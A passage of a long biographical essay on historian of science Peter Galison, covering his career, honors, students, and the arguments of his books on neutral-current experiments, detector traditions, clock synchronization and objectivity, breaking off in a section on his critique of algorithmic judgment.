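# Peter Galison: career, books, films and views on algorithmic judgment

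## Education, university posts and honors

Peter Galison (born May 17, 1955, in New York City) is an American historian of science and physicist at Harvard University. Historians of science study how people came to know what they know about nature, including who did the work, what equipment they used, and why colleagues believed the result. Galison works mainly on the history of twentieth-century physics. The first question on his Harvard department page, *Prof. Peter L. Galison*, is what convinces people at a given time that an experiment is correct.

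Galison divides physicists into three subcultures (experimenters, instrument makers and theorists), each with its own skills, standards and pace of change. *How Experiments End* (1987), *Image and Logic* (1997) and *Einstein's Clocks, Poincaré's Maps* (2003) cover these groups in that order. *Objectivity* (2007), written with the historian Lorraine Daston, is a history of what scientists have meant by that word. Galison also makes documentary films and belongs to the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration, which published the first image of a black hole in 2019. Since then he has argued publicly against replacing human judgment with algorithms.

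### Education

Before college Galison spent a year in a physics laboratory at the École Polytechnique, a science and engineering school in Paris. He then went to Harvard, planning to combine mathematics and sculpture. He told Maura Burke in *On Trying*, a February 2026 interview in Shells and Pebbles, that the art department thought this was a great idea but the mathematicians thought it was terrible. He was starting as a second-year student and had to choose a major at once.

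Gerald Holton's *Thematic Origins of Scientific Thought* and Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* pointed Galison to the history of science. Holton, a Harvard physicist and historian, looked for the deep, recurring commitments that scientists bring to their work. Kuhn described long stretches of research under a shared framework that give way to abrupt changes of framework. Galison ended up studying physics together with European intellectual history. Daston, then a graduate student, graded his senior thesis, according to Harvard University's 2025 medal citation, *Lorraine Daston*. In 1977, Harvard awarded him a bachelor's degree, summa cum laude, and a master's degree in the history of science.

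Galison then spent a year at the University of Cambridge, where he earned an M.Phil. in history and philosophy of science in 1978. He worked mainly with the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. He also studied with Gerd Buchdahl, a historian and philosopher of science, and their work that year was mostly on one book, Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*.

### The two doctoral theses

Accounts of Galison's doctorate differ. Harvard Gazette's *Two University Professors appointed* (2006) lists one degree, a PhD in physics and history of science from 1983. In the 2026 interview, Galison said he first wrote a history dissertation called "How Experiments End". Then, during a three-year postdoctoral fellowship, the physicist Steven Weinberg suggested a second PhD, in physics. Galison had already done the coursework and wrote the physics thesis between 1981 and 1983.

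Galison certainly wrote two theses, which his publication list groups under a single entry, *I. How Experiments End* (1983), with the first part in history of science and the second in physics. They had different advisers. *Peter L. Galison*, a page in the History Dissertation DB, a database of history doctorates, names the historian Erwin Hiebert as adviser on the first part. For the second, Caltech's *Former Ph.D. Students*, the theoretical physicist John Preskill's list of his graduates, includes Galison, with Howard Georgi of Harvard as co-adviser.

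The order of events in Galison's account also fits the dates. From 1980 through 1983 he was a Junior Fellow in Harvard's Society of Fellows, which supports young scholars' independent research, and this must be the three-year fellowship he mentions in the interview. The sources do not show that he received a history doctorate before the physics one, since the history database also dates the history dissertation to 1983. Galison probably wrote most of the history first and the physics second, and Harvard probably conferred a single joint degree at the end. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Peter Galison* lists a 1983 PhD "in theoretical high-energy physics and in the history of science".

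The physics thesis has the title "Large Weak Isospin and the W Mass", which places it in the theory of the weak force, the force behind some kinds of radioactive decay. The W is a heavy charged particle that carries this force. Weak isospin is a number that the theory assigns to particles and fields, and it governs how they interact with the W. In the simplest version of the theory, which Weinberg helped to create, the W gets its mass from a field with weak isospin 1/2. A definite relation then holds, to a first approximation:

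M_W = M_Z cos θ_W

Here M_W is the mass of the W, M_Z is the mass of its neutral partner, the Z, and θ_W is an angle that experimenters can measure in other ways. If fields with larger weak isospin also contributed to the masses, they would usually change this relation, so a precise measurement of the W mass is evidence about whether such fields exist. The topic was timely because physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, first detected the W in 1983.

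### Stanford, 1982–1992

Galison started at Stanford in 1982, shortly before he finished his physics thesis, if the official dates are right. The biographical entry *Galison, Peter (Louis)* lists him as assistant professor until 1985, associate professor until 1990 and then professor of the philosophy of physics, with a role in running the history of science program.

At Stanford, Galison divided his time between philosophy and physics, because history of science was only getting started there and the history department had mixed feelings about it. He later heard that someone in the department had asked why it would want history of science, comparing the subject to a history of toys. Galison tells the story without much rancor and says he thinks the history of toys is a great subject, citing the Wright brothers' kites. He eventually grew close to the historians, especially James Sheehan and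 Barton Bernstein, and wrote with Bernstein on the debates over the hydrogen bomb.

Philosophers often count Galison in the "Stanford school", along with Nancy Cartwright, John Dupré and Ian Hacking. Its members start from what scientists do in practice and doubt that the sciences form one unified system with physics as its foundation. Galison found a similar lack of unity within physics itself. He co-edited *The Disunity of Science* (1996, with David Stump), which takes its title from this theme. His other co-edited volumes include *Big Science* (1992, with Bruce Hevly), *Picturing Science, Producing Art* (1998, with Caroline Jones), *The Architecture of Science* (1999, with Emily Thompson), *Atmospheric Flight in the Twentieth Century* (2000, with Alex Roland), *Scientific Authorship* (2003, with Mario Biagioli) and *Einstein for the 21st Century* (2008, with Holton and Silvan Schweber).

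### Harvard since 1992

Galison returned to Harvard in 1992 as professor of the history of science and of physics. He chaired the Department of the History of Science from 1993 through 1997. In 1994 he took up the Mallinckrodt professorship, a named chair covering both subjects. Harvard made him a Harvard College Professor in 2001, a title awarded for undergraduate teaching.

Harvard appointed Galison to his highest post, Joseph Pellegrino University Professor, on January 24, 2006. He succeeded the biologist E. O. Wilson in the chair, according to Harvard Magazine's *University Professors*. The philosopher Robert Nozick had also held it. Harvard created the rank of University Professor in 1935 for scholars whose work crosses boundaries between fields, and it had 17 active holders before Galison and the historian Laurel Thatcher Ulrich joined them. University Professors report directly to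 Harvard's president, while other professors report to the dean of a school, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Galison, Ulrich Nab New Titles*.

Galison was already teaching across departments. He had given a course on scientific realism (roughly, whether the things that theories describe really exist) with the philosopher Hilary Putnam and one on technology and privacy with the law professor Martha Minow. He had also taught a seminar on architecture and science with the architectural historian Antoine Picon and a course on filming scientific practice with the filmmaker Robb Moss. Galison told the *Gazette* that such teaching was essential to him because much of his research follows science as it moves between laboratories, into technology and back, and between secret and open work. He is the founding director of Harvard's Collection of Historical Scientific Instruments.

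### Students

Naomi Oreskes came to the history of science through a Galison course. She was a doctoral student in geology at Stanford when she picked "The Growth of Scientific Knowledge" from the catalog as an outside class. After the midterm, Galison walked up to her and asked, "Who are you?" (Mancini, 2021, *2021 Distinguished Alumni Award Presented to Naomi Oreskes*). Her book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) describes how a few people and institutions manufactured doubt about health and environmental science.

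Galison and the geologist Marco Einaudi co-advised Oreskes on a special degree that combined geology with its history. By Einaudi's account, Oreskes "basically wrote two PhD theses in four and a half years", one doing geology and the other examining how geologists had used their observations in the past. Galison had done something similar in physics a few years earlier. Oreskes finished in 1990 and is now Galison's colleague at Harvard.

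The history dissertation database lists more than forty other doctoral students of Galison's. They include Alex Wellerstein, who writes on the history of nuclear weapons and secrecy; Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry; David Kaiser and Michael Gordin, historians of modern science who later edited a collection with Galison; and Cathryn Carson, a historian of physics at Berkeley. The American Physical Society's *Peter Galison, of Harvard University, 2018 Pais Prize Awardee* summarizes a talk in which Carson described the students as "spokes radiating out from Peter."

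### Honors

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Galison in 1992. Its member page, *Peter Louis Galison*, lists his specialty as history and does not link the election to a particular book.

In 1997 Galison received a MacArthur Fellowship, a five-year grant that recipients may spend as they like. The MacArthur Foundation's profile *Peter L. Galison* (1997) emphasizes his work on the three subcultures and the idea of trading zones, which he adapted from anthropology. A trading zone is a setting where groups with different beliefs work out a limited shared language and cooperate without agreeing on fundamentals. *Image and Logic*, the book that develops the idea at length, won the History of Science Society's Pfizer Award in October 1998. In 1999 the Max Planck Society and the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation gave Galison their joint Max Planck prize. His biographies don't link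 this prize to any single work.

Galison received the 2018 Abraham Pais Prize, the American Physical Society's award for the history of physics. His own biography, Harvard University's *About*, dates it to 2017, while Harvard University's *Peter L. Galison*, on the site of the instrument collection, gives 2018. The society announces its awards well ahead: according to EPS News' *2019 APS Abraham Pais Prize for History of Physics to Helge Kragh* (2018), it announced the 2019 winners on October 23, 2018. On that calendar, Galison would have received the news in the autumn of 2017. He gave the prize lecture on March 5, 2018, at a meeting in Los Angeles whose program is in the American Physical Society's *Pais Prize Session* (2018).

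The citation praised Galison for clarifying the roles of experiment, instruments and theory in producing scientific knowledge, and also mentioned his mentoring and "innovative filmmaking". Harvard University's *Peter Galison named recipient of the American Physical Society's 2018 Abraham Pais Prize* notes that Holton, whose book helped draw Galison into the field, won the same prize in 2008.

The whole EHT collaboration won the 2020 Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics for the black hole image. Galison had worked in the group that produced the picture. The collaboration also received the Einstein Medal and a group award from the Royal Astronomical Society for the same result. Galison is a Fellow of the American Physical Society and a member of the American Philosophical Society. His Harvard biographies list no individual honors from 2025 or 2026.

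### Current work and unfinished books

In 2026, Galison divided his career into three stages: history and philosophy of science together with physics, then filmmaking, and, for the last ten years, black holes. The stages overlap a good deal. His first film dates from 2000, before two of his four main books, and he has never stopped writing history. He now directs the Black Hole Initiative, a research center at Harvard. According to his Harvard physics department page, *Peter L. Galison*, he also leads the science team for the Black Hole Explorer, a project to take sharper images of black holes.

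Two books remain unpublished. One of them, *Building Crashing Thinking*, has been in progress for more than a decade. When de Stefano interviewed Galison in the summer of 2014 (*From Objectivity to the Scientific Self*, 2015), the book was already due to complete the trilogy that began with *How Experiments End* and *Image and Logic*. Its subject has shifted somewhat from physics to the self. Galison wants to know how familiar technologies change people's idea of what a self is, and what people must already believe about the self before they can conceive of a given technology. He explained the second question by referring to Kant, who asked what has to be in place before any experience is possible, though in Galison's version these conditions change over time.

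The book's first case is the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. Leonardo da Vinci had advised artists to look for shapes in clouds and cracked walls to exercise their imagination. By the late nineteenth century, testers were using such shapes to measure imagination, which they treated as one of several mental faculties, each with its own test. A talk on the same project, Galison (2018), *How Technology Changes Our Concept of the Self*, adds a case from Freud, whose early idea of a mental censor drew on the techniques Russian border guards used to keep out dangerous texts.

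Galison is "now finishing" the book, according to his biography, but it is not among the works marked as submitted or forthcoming on his 2026 publication list, Harvard University's *Publications*, so publication does not look imminent. Another book he planned in 2006, about Einstein's friendship with Friedrich Adler, a physicist, philosopher and political assassin, is absent from the lists of books in his later biographies.

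*Invisibilities: Seeing and Unseeing the Anthropocene*, written with Caroline Jones, an art historian at MIT, is further along. "Anthropocene" is a name for the present age, in which human activity alters the whole planet. In the abstract of a 2023 talk, *Invisibilities*, Galison wrote that climate change does enormous damage, but its causes are very hard to show in a way that people feel. He and Jones study the photographs and films that did move public opinion or national policy, as well as what keeps environmental harm out of sight, from physical difficulty to legal obstruction. Galison said in February 2026 that he was finishing the book. The 2026 list has it as submitted to Zone Books, the publisher of *Objectivity*, with no publication date.

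## How physicists reach agreement: experiments, instruments and clocks

### *How Experiments End*: the search for neutral currents

In *How Experiments End*, Galison asks how experimenters decide that an effect is real and that they can stop looking for mistakes. Equipment can produce a false result in more ways than anyone has time to check. In the earliest of the book's three cases, Albert Einstein and the physicist Wander de Haas measured the gyromagnetic ratio, which relates an object's magnetism to its rotation, and got 1, although the accepted value is about 2. Franklin (1988) notes in a review of the book, also titled *How Experiments End*, that they stopped looking for errors because their theory also gave 1.

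The most recent case is the search for weak neutral currents in the early 1970s, which Galison first described in an article, *How the first neutral-current experiments ended* (1983). A neutrino has no electric charge and barely interacts with matter except through the weak force. When one hits an atomic nucleus, it often turns into a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, and a shower of hadrons (particles such as protons and pions) flies out. Physicists call this a charged current, because electric charge passes between the neutrino and the nucleus. In a neutral current the neutrino stays a neutrino and leaves unseen, so the detector shows a shower without a muon. The number experimenters wanted was

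R = (neutral-current events) / (charged-current events)

Around 1970 hardly anyone expected R to be much above zero. Experimenters had looked for neutral currents in the decays of short-lived particles called kaons, and had ruled out some of these decays down to a rate of one in a million. Physicists later understood that those decays are a special case.

Gargamelle at CERN and E1A at Fermilab, near Chicago, both found neutral currents, though neither was designed to do so. The physicists who planned them mainly wanted to detect the W particle and to study what protons are made of. E1A's original electronics would record an event only if a muon reached the far end of the detector, so the experiment could not have found neutral currents.

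In 1971 the Dutch theorist Gerard 't Hooft proved that Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam's theory was renormalizable, which means roughly that physicists could calculate with it to any accuracy without adding new unknown quantities at each step. The theory required neutral currents, and by early 1973 other theorists had calculated that R should be above 0.18. Weinberg phoned Carlo Rubbia, one of E1A's leaders, to press for a search. The group then added a trigger that fired on the energy of the shower alone.

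Gargamelle was a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles for cameras to photograph. Its main problem was neutrons. Neutrinos from the beam also hit the magnets, the floor and the chamber's supports, and knocked neutrons loose. A neutron has no charge, so it enters the liquid without leaving a trail. If it hits a nucleus, the photograph shows a shower without a muon, just as it would for a neutral current.

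The physicists could not see these neutrons come in, but they could identify some that started inside the tank. In an "associated event", a neutrino produces a muon and a neutron in the liquid, and the neutron makes its own shower farther along. André Rousset used these events to estimate the rest. He treated the neutrons as in equilibrium with the beam, so that about as many enter the tank as leave it. Let p be the average chance that a neutron born in the tank hits something before it gets out. (For a neutron that starts a distance L from the end of the tank, this chance is 1 − e^(−L/λ), where λ is the typical distance a neutron travels in the liquid.) If neutrons make N showers in the tank, pN of them are associated events and (1 − p)N come from outside. Therefore

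B / AS = (1 − p) / p

where B is the number of false neutral currents and AS is the number of associated events. If p were 0.6, for example, 30 associated events would imply about 20 false neutral currents.

In March 1973 the group had 130 neutral-current candidates against 551 charged-current events, a ratio of 0.24 before any correction for neutrons. Rousset's method and several computer simulations both indicated that neutrons could explain at most 20% of the excess. According to Galison, many members found Rousset's argument especially convincing, but it took up only one sentence in the published paper.

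Other members cared more about one photograph. In January 1973 a scanner in Aachen, one of the women who searched the film for unusual events, noticed a strange track but misclassified it. A research student, Franz Hasert, recognized it as a single electron, apparently struck by a neutrino. Very few other processes could produce such a picture, but the group still spent almost seven months making sure. Then Rubbia let it be known that Fermilab was close behind, which settled when to publish. Paul Musset announced the result on July 19.

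E1A had a different problem. Its detector measured the shower first and then detected muons behind thick iron, which muons pass through easily and hadrons mostly do not. A muon that left at a wide angle missed the muon detector, so the event looked like a neutral current. At Harvard, Larry Sulak and several undergraduates estimated these losses with a Monte Carlo program, which uses random numbers to simulate large numbers of events. They found R = 0.42 ± 0.08, which the group revised to 0.29 ± 0.09 when more data came in.

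David Cline and Alfred Mann, the other two leaders, did not quite trust this. Cline had spent years setting very low limits on neutral currents in kaon decay and disliked relying on simulations. They moved a muon detector closer to the showers to catch the wide-angle muons, and replaced a four-foot iron filter with 13 inches of steel to make room. Some hadrons now passed through the steel and looked like muons. Suppose there are really 100 neutral-current and 400 charged-current events, so R is 0.25. If hadrons from 30 of the 100 neutral-current events get through, the physicists will count 70 neutral-current and 430 charged-current events, and R drops to 0.16. Corrections for escaping muons then lower it further.

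In October the group assumed that 13% of showers punched through, which was less than half the eventual figure. By November, E1A's physicists had drafted a paper reporting R = 0.05 ± 0.05, effectively no neutral currents, and a letter telling the Gargamelle group about the result. Fermilab's director advised them to wait. They never sent the letter, but Rubbia took an unsigned copy to Europe. CERN's director general, worried about public embarrassment, called in the Gargamelle physicists and cross-examined them, but they stood by their result.

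In December, Cline wrote in a memorandum, "At present I don't see how to make these effects go away." Five of the twenty candidates had no hint of a muon track even where it should have been easy to see. Five days later, three colleagues finished a rigorous study of the punchthrough, and R rose to between 0.12 and 0.15. The collaboration published its original paper in April 1974 and the new results in June. Physicists joked that E1A had discovered "alternating neutral currents". Gargamelle's physicists had tested their neutron estimates in special runs with protons. Haidt, a participant, also credits new experimental information with confirming Gargamelle's claim in the months after publication, in his history *The Discovery of Weak Neutral Currents*. By June 1974 other groups were reporting neutral currents too.

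Galison concludes that neither experiment had a moment of discovery. Different people came to believe in the effect for different reasons and at different times. Large collaborations also did internally much of what the wider community used to do, including repeating the whole experiment.

Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science, reached a very different conclusion in *Against Putting the Phenomena First* (1984). Franklin summarizes Pickering as arguing that the discovery of neutral currents was a change in how physicists interpreted their data, and that their conclusion might change if their practice changed again. The title means that historians shouldn't explain physicists' belief in neutral currents by the fact that neutral currents exist.

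Some of Galison's own evidence supports Pickering. In 1963, physicists at CERN put a limit of about 3% on one kind of neutral current, and some of them later withdrew it. Galison also writes that from April 1973 the Gargamelle group aimed to justify a number that agreed with the Weinberg–Salam theory.

Galison accepts that theory affects what experimenters look for and when they stop. In the book he separates long-term commitments (here, the hope of unifying the weak and electromagnetic forces) from medium-term ones (a family of theories) and short-term ones (the Weinberg–Salam theory itself). But he thinks Pickering treats both theory and experiment as too flexible. Theorists can't adjust a serious theory to fit anything, and experimenters' skills and equipment also limit the conclusions they can reach. His best example is Cline, who gave up a null result that would have vindicated his own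 earlier work and taken the discovery away from CERN.

This seems right about E1A's reversal. The group changed its answer largely because it measured how many hadrons get through steel, and that number doesn't depend on whether neutral currents exist. Pickering's argument is stronger about when physicists stop. E1A's physicists kept looking for errors while they disagreed with CERN and stopped once they agreed, much as Einstein and de Haas had stopped when they got 1. Franklin, who mostly sides with Galison, thinks it is reasonable to stop when a result agrees with earlier results or with theory, but he complains that Galison says too little about why more direct and more stable results deserve belief.

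### *Image and Logic*: subcultures and trading zones

Cline and Sulak had different ideas of good evidence. Cline looked for one perfect event, while Sulak counted many. In *Image and Logic*, Galison traces this difference back through the history of particle detectors.

The image tradition began with the cloud chamber, in which droplets form along the path of a charged particle. Its inventor, the Scottish physicist C. T. R. Wilson, wanted to find the simplest possible raindrop, one that forms around a single charged particle. He studied weather and physics at the same time for years, although the Royal Society's archive has split his notebooks into a "meteorology" series and a "physics" series. Nuclear emulsions (photographic material that records tracks directly) and bubble chambers followed. Physicists in this tradition hoped for what they called golden events, single pictures clear enough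 to establish a new particle.

The logic tradition began with Geiger counters and continued with spark chambers and wire chambers. Physicists connected these detectors to circuits that recorded an event only when a chosen combination of them fired, and argued from the counts. Each approach had a disadvantage. E1A's physicists could expect about a hundred times as many neutrino events per day as Gargamelle's, but they got less detail about each one.

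Physicists from the different traditions also disagreed about how to run a laboratory. At Berkeley, Luis Alvarez organized bubble-chamber work like a factory, with machines for the repetitive measurements and people to notice anything odd. Many logic physicists refused to work this way, Galison (1999) writes in *What can particle physicists count on?*, his outline for a symposium on the book. They thought an experimenter should build, run and analyze the experiment, and be able to change it while it was running.

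The two traditions merged in the last quarter of the twentieth century. In a device such as the time projection chamber, electronics record pulses and a computer turns them into three-dimensional pictures, so physicists no longer have to choose between getting detailed images and recording a large number of events.

Kent Staley, a philosopher of science, objected in 1999 that both traditions rely on statistical argument. *Peter Galison, Image and Logic* (2000), a review in *Philosophy of Science*, cites his paper as forthcoming under the title "Golden Events and Statistics: What's Wrong with Galison's Image/Logic Distinction?" A picture is good evidence only if other processes would rarely produce one like it, which is a statistical claim. The neutral-current case supports this. In October 1973 Cline thought he might have a "gold-plated" event, but he dropped it after calculating that other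 processes could be expected to produce about one such event.

Galison replied to Staley in the same journal, *Perspectives on Science*. In his outline of the book, Galison groups detectors by the form of argument their users made, but also by who trained whom and which techniques the detectors shared. Alvarez's bubble chamber and Wilson's cloud chamber belong together by training and technique, regardless of how their users used statistics. Staley's point still weakens the contrast between one picture and many counts, because physicists on both sides needed to estimate background and differed mostly in which estimates they trusted.

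The book's longer argument is with Thomas Kuhn. In Kuhn's picture, a revolution changes theory, observation and standards of evidence together, like the sudden switch from seeing a duck to seeing a rabbit in the same drawing. Scientists on either side of the break have trouble understanding each other. Galison thinks this gives theory too much power. In *Author's Response* (1999), his reply to reviewers, he writes that theorists, experimenters and instrument makers "do not march in lockstep". Their breaks come at different times, so when one group changes its ideas, the others usually carry on. He compares this to a brick wall, which is strong because the joints in one row don't line up with those in the next. Measurements of the gyromagnetic ratio, for example, continued through classical electromagnetism, Niels Bohr's early quantum theory and modern quantum mechanics.

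Galison doesn't claim that all of physics is continuous. Medieval mechanics has a lot in common with Galileo's, and Galileo's with nineteenth-century mechanics, but medieval and nineteenth-century mechanics may share little. His argument also creates a new problem, because if the three subcultures differ in their concepts and standards, the breakdown in communication that Kuhn described could happen every day between physicists in neighboring offices.

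Galison's solution is the trading zone. Anthropologists had found that two peoples can agree on an exchange even when the goods mean quite different things to each. To trade, they often develop a pidgin, a reduced language with a limited purpose and no native speakers. A pidgin becomes a creole when it grows enough for people to learn it as a first language and use it for everything.

During the Second World War, physicists and electrical engineers at MIT's Radiation Laboratory had to design radar together, and at first they could barely communicate. The physicists wanted to start from the fundamental equations of electromagnetism, but real equipment was too complicated for that. The engineers' methods worked well for radio and telephones but failed for microwaves. The two groups gradually learned to describe components with the physicists' concepts and combine them with the engineers' circuit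 algebra. Galison compares the physicists' contribution to vocabulary and the engineers' to grammar. By the end of the war, this shared language, or pidgin, had become a field of its own, microwave physics.

Designers of nuclear weapons developed Monte Carlo simulation for problems too complex for theory and too remote from laboratory materials for experiment. Galison describes it as another trading zone. For a time, its specialists fit in with neither theorists nor experimenters. By 1973, both neutral-current groups depended on it.

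In the 2026 interview with Shells and Pebbles, Galison gave the example of duck hunters and conservationists who want to save a wetland from a developer who would build something like a mall. They have completely different reasons and probably different politics, but they can agree on this one goal and work together. The example explains very well how groups can cooperate without shared principles. It explains less about pidgins, because hunters and conservationists already speak the same language, while the radar engineers and physicists had to build one.

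The philosopher Alan Chalmers asked how the idea applies when the same people do both theory and experiment, as many did in the nineteenth century. Galison answered that it applies only if the two kinds of work are somewhat independent of each other, because otherwise there is nothing to trade.

### *Einstein's Clocks, Poincaré's Maps*: setting distant clocks

Two people who want to compare times at distant places also need a procedure that both accept. Suppose that A has a clock in one city and B has a clock in another. A sends a signal when A's clock reads t₁. B returns it at once, and it reaches A at t₂. If the signal takes equally long in both directions, B's clock should have read

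t_B = (t₁ + t₂) / 2

when the signal arrived. Say that A sends a telegraph signal at 10:00:00.0 and gets it back at 10:00:00.4. B's clock should have read 10:00:00.2. If it read 10:00:00.5, it is 0.3 seconds fast.

With their clocks set, A and B can find their difference in longitude. The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or one degree every four minutes. If the Sun is highest at A when the clocks read 12:00 and highest at B when they read 12:40, B is 10 degrees west of A. If B had ignored the 0.2 seconds that the signal took to arrive, B's calculated position would be off by about 90 meters at the equator.

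The formula works only if the signal takes the same time each way. To check this, A and B would have to time each leg separately, which requires clocks that are already synchronized. Henri Poincaré, the French mathematician, pointed out this circularity in 1898 and concluded that simultaneity at a distance is partly a convention. In 1905 Einstein defined light's travel time as the same in both directions and showed that observers in relative motion will disagree about which events are simultaneous. If a light flashes in the middle of a moving train car, passengers say the light reaches both ends at once, while people on the platform say it reaches the rear first, because the rear is moving toward it.

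For most of the twentieth century, historians explained relativity through the physics of the time, especially electron theory and experiments on the ether, according to *Poincaré on clocks and radio waves in the ether*. Galison looked at what Einstein and Poincaré did for a living. Einstein worked at the Swiss patent office in Bern from June 1902. When Galison searched old patents and industrial records, he found an enormous industry in coordinated clocks, as he recalled in Edge's *Einstein and Poincaré*. He had long found it implausible that Einstein could spend his days on new inventions and keep them entirely apart from his physics.

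Galison expected to find a parallel in Poincaré's work, but his first idea about where to look was wrong, and he told Shells and Pebbles that he tried repeatedly before giving it up. He found the parallel in Poincaré's post at the Bureau of Longitude in Paris, where surveyors used telegraph signals to make maps. Galison was surprised that they routinely corrected for the signals' travel time, though Poincaré wrote in 1898 that people neglected this correction in practice.

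The historian Alberto Martínez (2004), in *Material History and Imaginary Clocks*, finds the case strong for Poincaré but weak for Einstein. Einstein often talked about how he arrived at relativity, and in those accounts he credited the philosophers David Hume and Ernst Mach, among others, but never mentioned clock patents. The Bern office approved fourteen patents for electrical clock systems in 1904, but no document shows that Einstein examined them.

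Galison writes four times in the book that in May 1905 Einstein explained his discovery to his friend Michele Besso by pointing to a clock tower in Bern and another in the village of Muri. Martínez also traced this story to Josef Sauter, a colleague of Einstein's at the patent office. In 1955, at 84, Sauter remembered Einstein saying, roughly, to suppose that one clock was on a tower in Bern and the other on a tower in Muri. Sauter did not mention Besso or any pointing.

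The argument itself also has a problem. Galison describes telegraphers and railway officials as producing simultaneity, but as Martínez points out, they were only synchronizing clocks. Nearly all of them assumed that distant events either are or are not simultaneous, whatever the clocks say. Einstein's novelty was to drop that assumption, and no clock system of the time required anyone to do so. This is probably the more serious objection, because it would stand even if someone found a clock patent with Einstein's notes on it.

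Galison has never claimed that the clocks caused the theory. In an interview that Martínez quotes, he says that coordinated clocks "did not cause Einstein to introduce the synchronizing procedure". But in *Time*, Galison (2024) still makes the broader claim that the material and abstract notions of time met "in essential ways" at the patent office and the Bureau.

The dates support Galison on Poincaré, who was active at the Bureau from 1894, published on the measurement of time in 1898, and in 1900 applied signal-setting to the physics of moving bodies. For Einstein the evidence is circumstantial, though there is more of it than Galison used. Martínez notes that Besso, the only person Einstein thanked in the 1905 paper, was an engineer who also worked at the patent office. Einstein's first biographer also reported in 1921 that Einstein saw a definite connection between what he learned at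 the office and his theoretical results. Martínez thinks it more likely that Einstein took the clock procedure from Poincaré, probably from the widely read paper of 1900. If so, practical timekeeping did influence relativity, but through the Bureau of Longitude in Paris.

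## Objectivity, expert judgment and algorithms

### *Objectivity* and the scientific atlas

Galison came to the history of objectivity through particle physics. He had found books with titles like *An Atlas of Cloud Chamber Pictures* and couldn't see why they were called atlases. One of them mentioned medical literature, so in the fall of 1989 he went to the basement of Stanford's medical library, as he told de Stefano. Doctors had produced thousands of atlases of the eye, the liver, X-rays and much else. Other scientists had made atlases of clouds, crystals and plants.

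Doctors use atlases to learn what normal skulls or hearts look like so they can recognize diseased ones. Galison (2019) explains in *Epistemic Virtues*, a talk for the website Edge, that physicists borrowed the format for the people who scanned bubble-chamber film. For them, a track outside the normal range could be a discovery.

The makers of these atlases wrote a great deal about objectivity and what kind of person could achieve it. Galison and Lorraine Daston first wrote about this in *The Image of Objectivity* (1992), an article that grew into the 2007 book. Atlases suited a long history because scientists kept making them for hundreds of years and meant them to outlast particular theories. The makers also had to tell their colleagues why they should trust the pictures.

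Daston and Galison describe three main ways of making such pictures, and bones show the differences well. In 1733 the English anatomist William Cheselden hung up a skeleton and viewed it through a camera obscura, which projects an image that an artist can trace. If the skeleton was too thin or had a cracked rib, he corrected the drawing, because he did not want a portrait of that particular skeleton. Daston and Galison call this approach truth-to-nature. Its users were afraid that the quirks of individual specimens would distract them from the form behind them. The corrected picture is clear and easy to teach from, and it applies to more than one body, but readers have to trust the anatomist's idea of a perfect skeleton. That seemed reasonable when the anatomist had a reputation for genius. By the nineteenth century, though, many more scientists were publishing their own idealized versions,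 and these contradicted each other.

From about the 1830s, atlas makers began to promise that they had interfered as little as possible. They would show one particular person's skull, such as case 23 in a Berlin museum, with all its flaws. Daston and Galison call this mechanical objectivity, a term that covers procedures such as tracing and photography as well as the use of machines. Some makers left in a yellow edge that they knew came from the microscope lens. Mechanical objectivity makes it harder for scientists to draw what their theory predicts. The astronomer Percival Lowell wanted to touch up his photographs of Mars to make the canals easier to see, but his editors insisted that he not do so. Mars has no canals, so the editors' rule was a good one. But the method often produced blurry black-and-white photographs that no medical student could learn from.

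A doctor also cannot tell from faithful pictures of many skulls whether a bump is a tumor or a normal variation. Atlas makers tried publishing atlases of normal variations, but the variations were endless. In the twentieth century many of them turned to trained judgment. According to a well-known atlas of electroencephalograms, which record electrical activity in the brain, a course of several weeks would teach people to tell different kinds of seizure apart, and they did not have to be geniuses. Early attempts to do the same job by frequency analysis did worse. Experts could now sort images that no existing rule could sort, and they could teach others to do it. But outsiders had to rely on the experts' training, because the experts could not write all of it down as a procedure.

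Daston and Galison therefore treat objectivity as one epistemic virtue among several. Galison (2015) writes in a later chapter on objectivity that it can conflict with teaching value, reproducibility, accuracy and even truth. For example, leaving in the yellow edge makes the picture more objective, in the nineteenth-century sense, but less accurate.

Galison also offers an explanation for the timing of the change. In earlier accounts of the mind, the will was one faculty among many, and reason was supposed to rule them. Around 1800, German philosophers put the will at the center of the self. He argues that scientists could not have seen their own will as the main danger to knowledge, or trained themselves to restrain it, before then. This is the most ambitious part of the argument and the hardest to test. The large number of contradictory pictures would explain much of the change without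 it.

The atlases are also imperfect evidence. A preface shows how its author wanted colleagues to see the work, but it may not show why. Csiszar (2015), a colleague of Galison's at Harvard who studies scientific journals, argues that appeals to objectivity cannot always be explained by epistemic virtue alone. He describes the virtues that people now associate with print as partly a rhetorical achievement. A historian would need to study one place and time closely to find out what an atlas maker stood to gain, and *Objectivity* mostly doesn't do this.

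Galison says that he and Daston deliberately gave up this kind of local history. In the 2026 interview with Shells and Pebbles, he compared it to studying the rise of Nazism in a single town, which can be done very well but will miss the importance of national radio. A few publishers sold scientific atlases across many countries, often in three languages, so a history of one laboratory would also miss a lot. This is a good defense of the book's claim that standards changed across many sciences, but it doesn't answer the question about motives.

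### The case against the algorists

Galison applied this history to courts and computers in "Algorists Dream of Objectivity", his chapter in *Possible Minds* (2019), John Brockman's collection of essays on AI. He uses "algorist" to mean someone who distrusts human judgment and equates objectivity with following a procedure.

Galison's first example is a 1996 review by William Grove and Paul Meehl, psychologists at the University of Minnesota. They compared predictions that experts made by studying a case and forming an impression with predictions made by putting the facts into a formula or statistical table. The predictions covered such things as new crimes, success in college and medical outcomes. The formula did at least as well as the experts in 128 of 136 studies. Grove and Meehl considered and rejected seventeen arguments for sticking with the experts. They thought it was unethical to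 keep preferring impressions.

Anne Milgram, his second example, was attorney general of New Jersey from 2007 to 2010. She found that the state had almost no data on whom it was arresting and jailing. She credited statistical methods with a 41% fall in murders in Camden, though a fall in one city could have many causes. She then led a team at the Arnold Foundation that built a risk score for judges. The team started with more than 900 risk factors and kept the nine that best predicted whether someone would commit a new crime, commit a violent one or miss a court date. Milgram compared judges to old-fashioned baseball scouts who relied on instinct. But she wanted judges to use the score alongside their own judgment, so she is a less pure algorist than Grove and Meehl.

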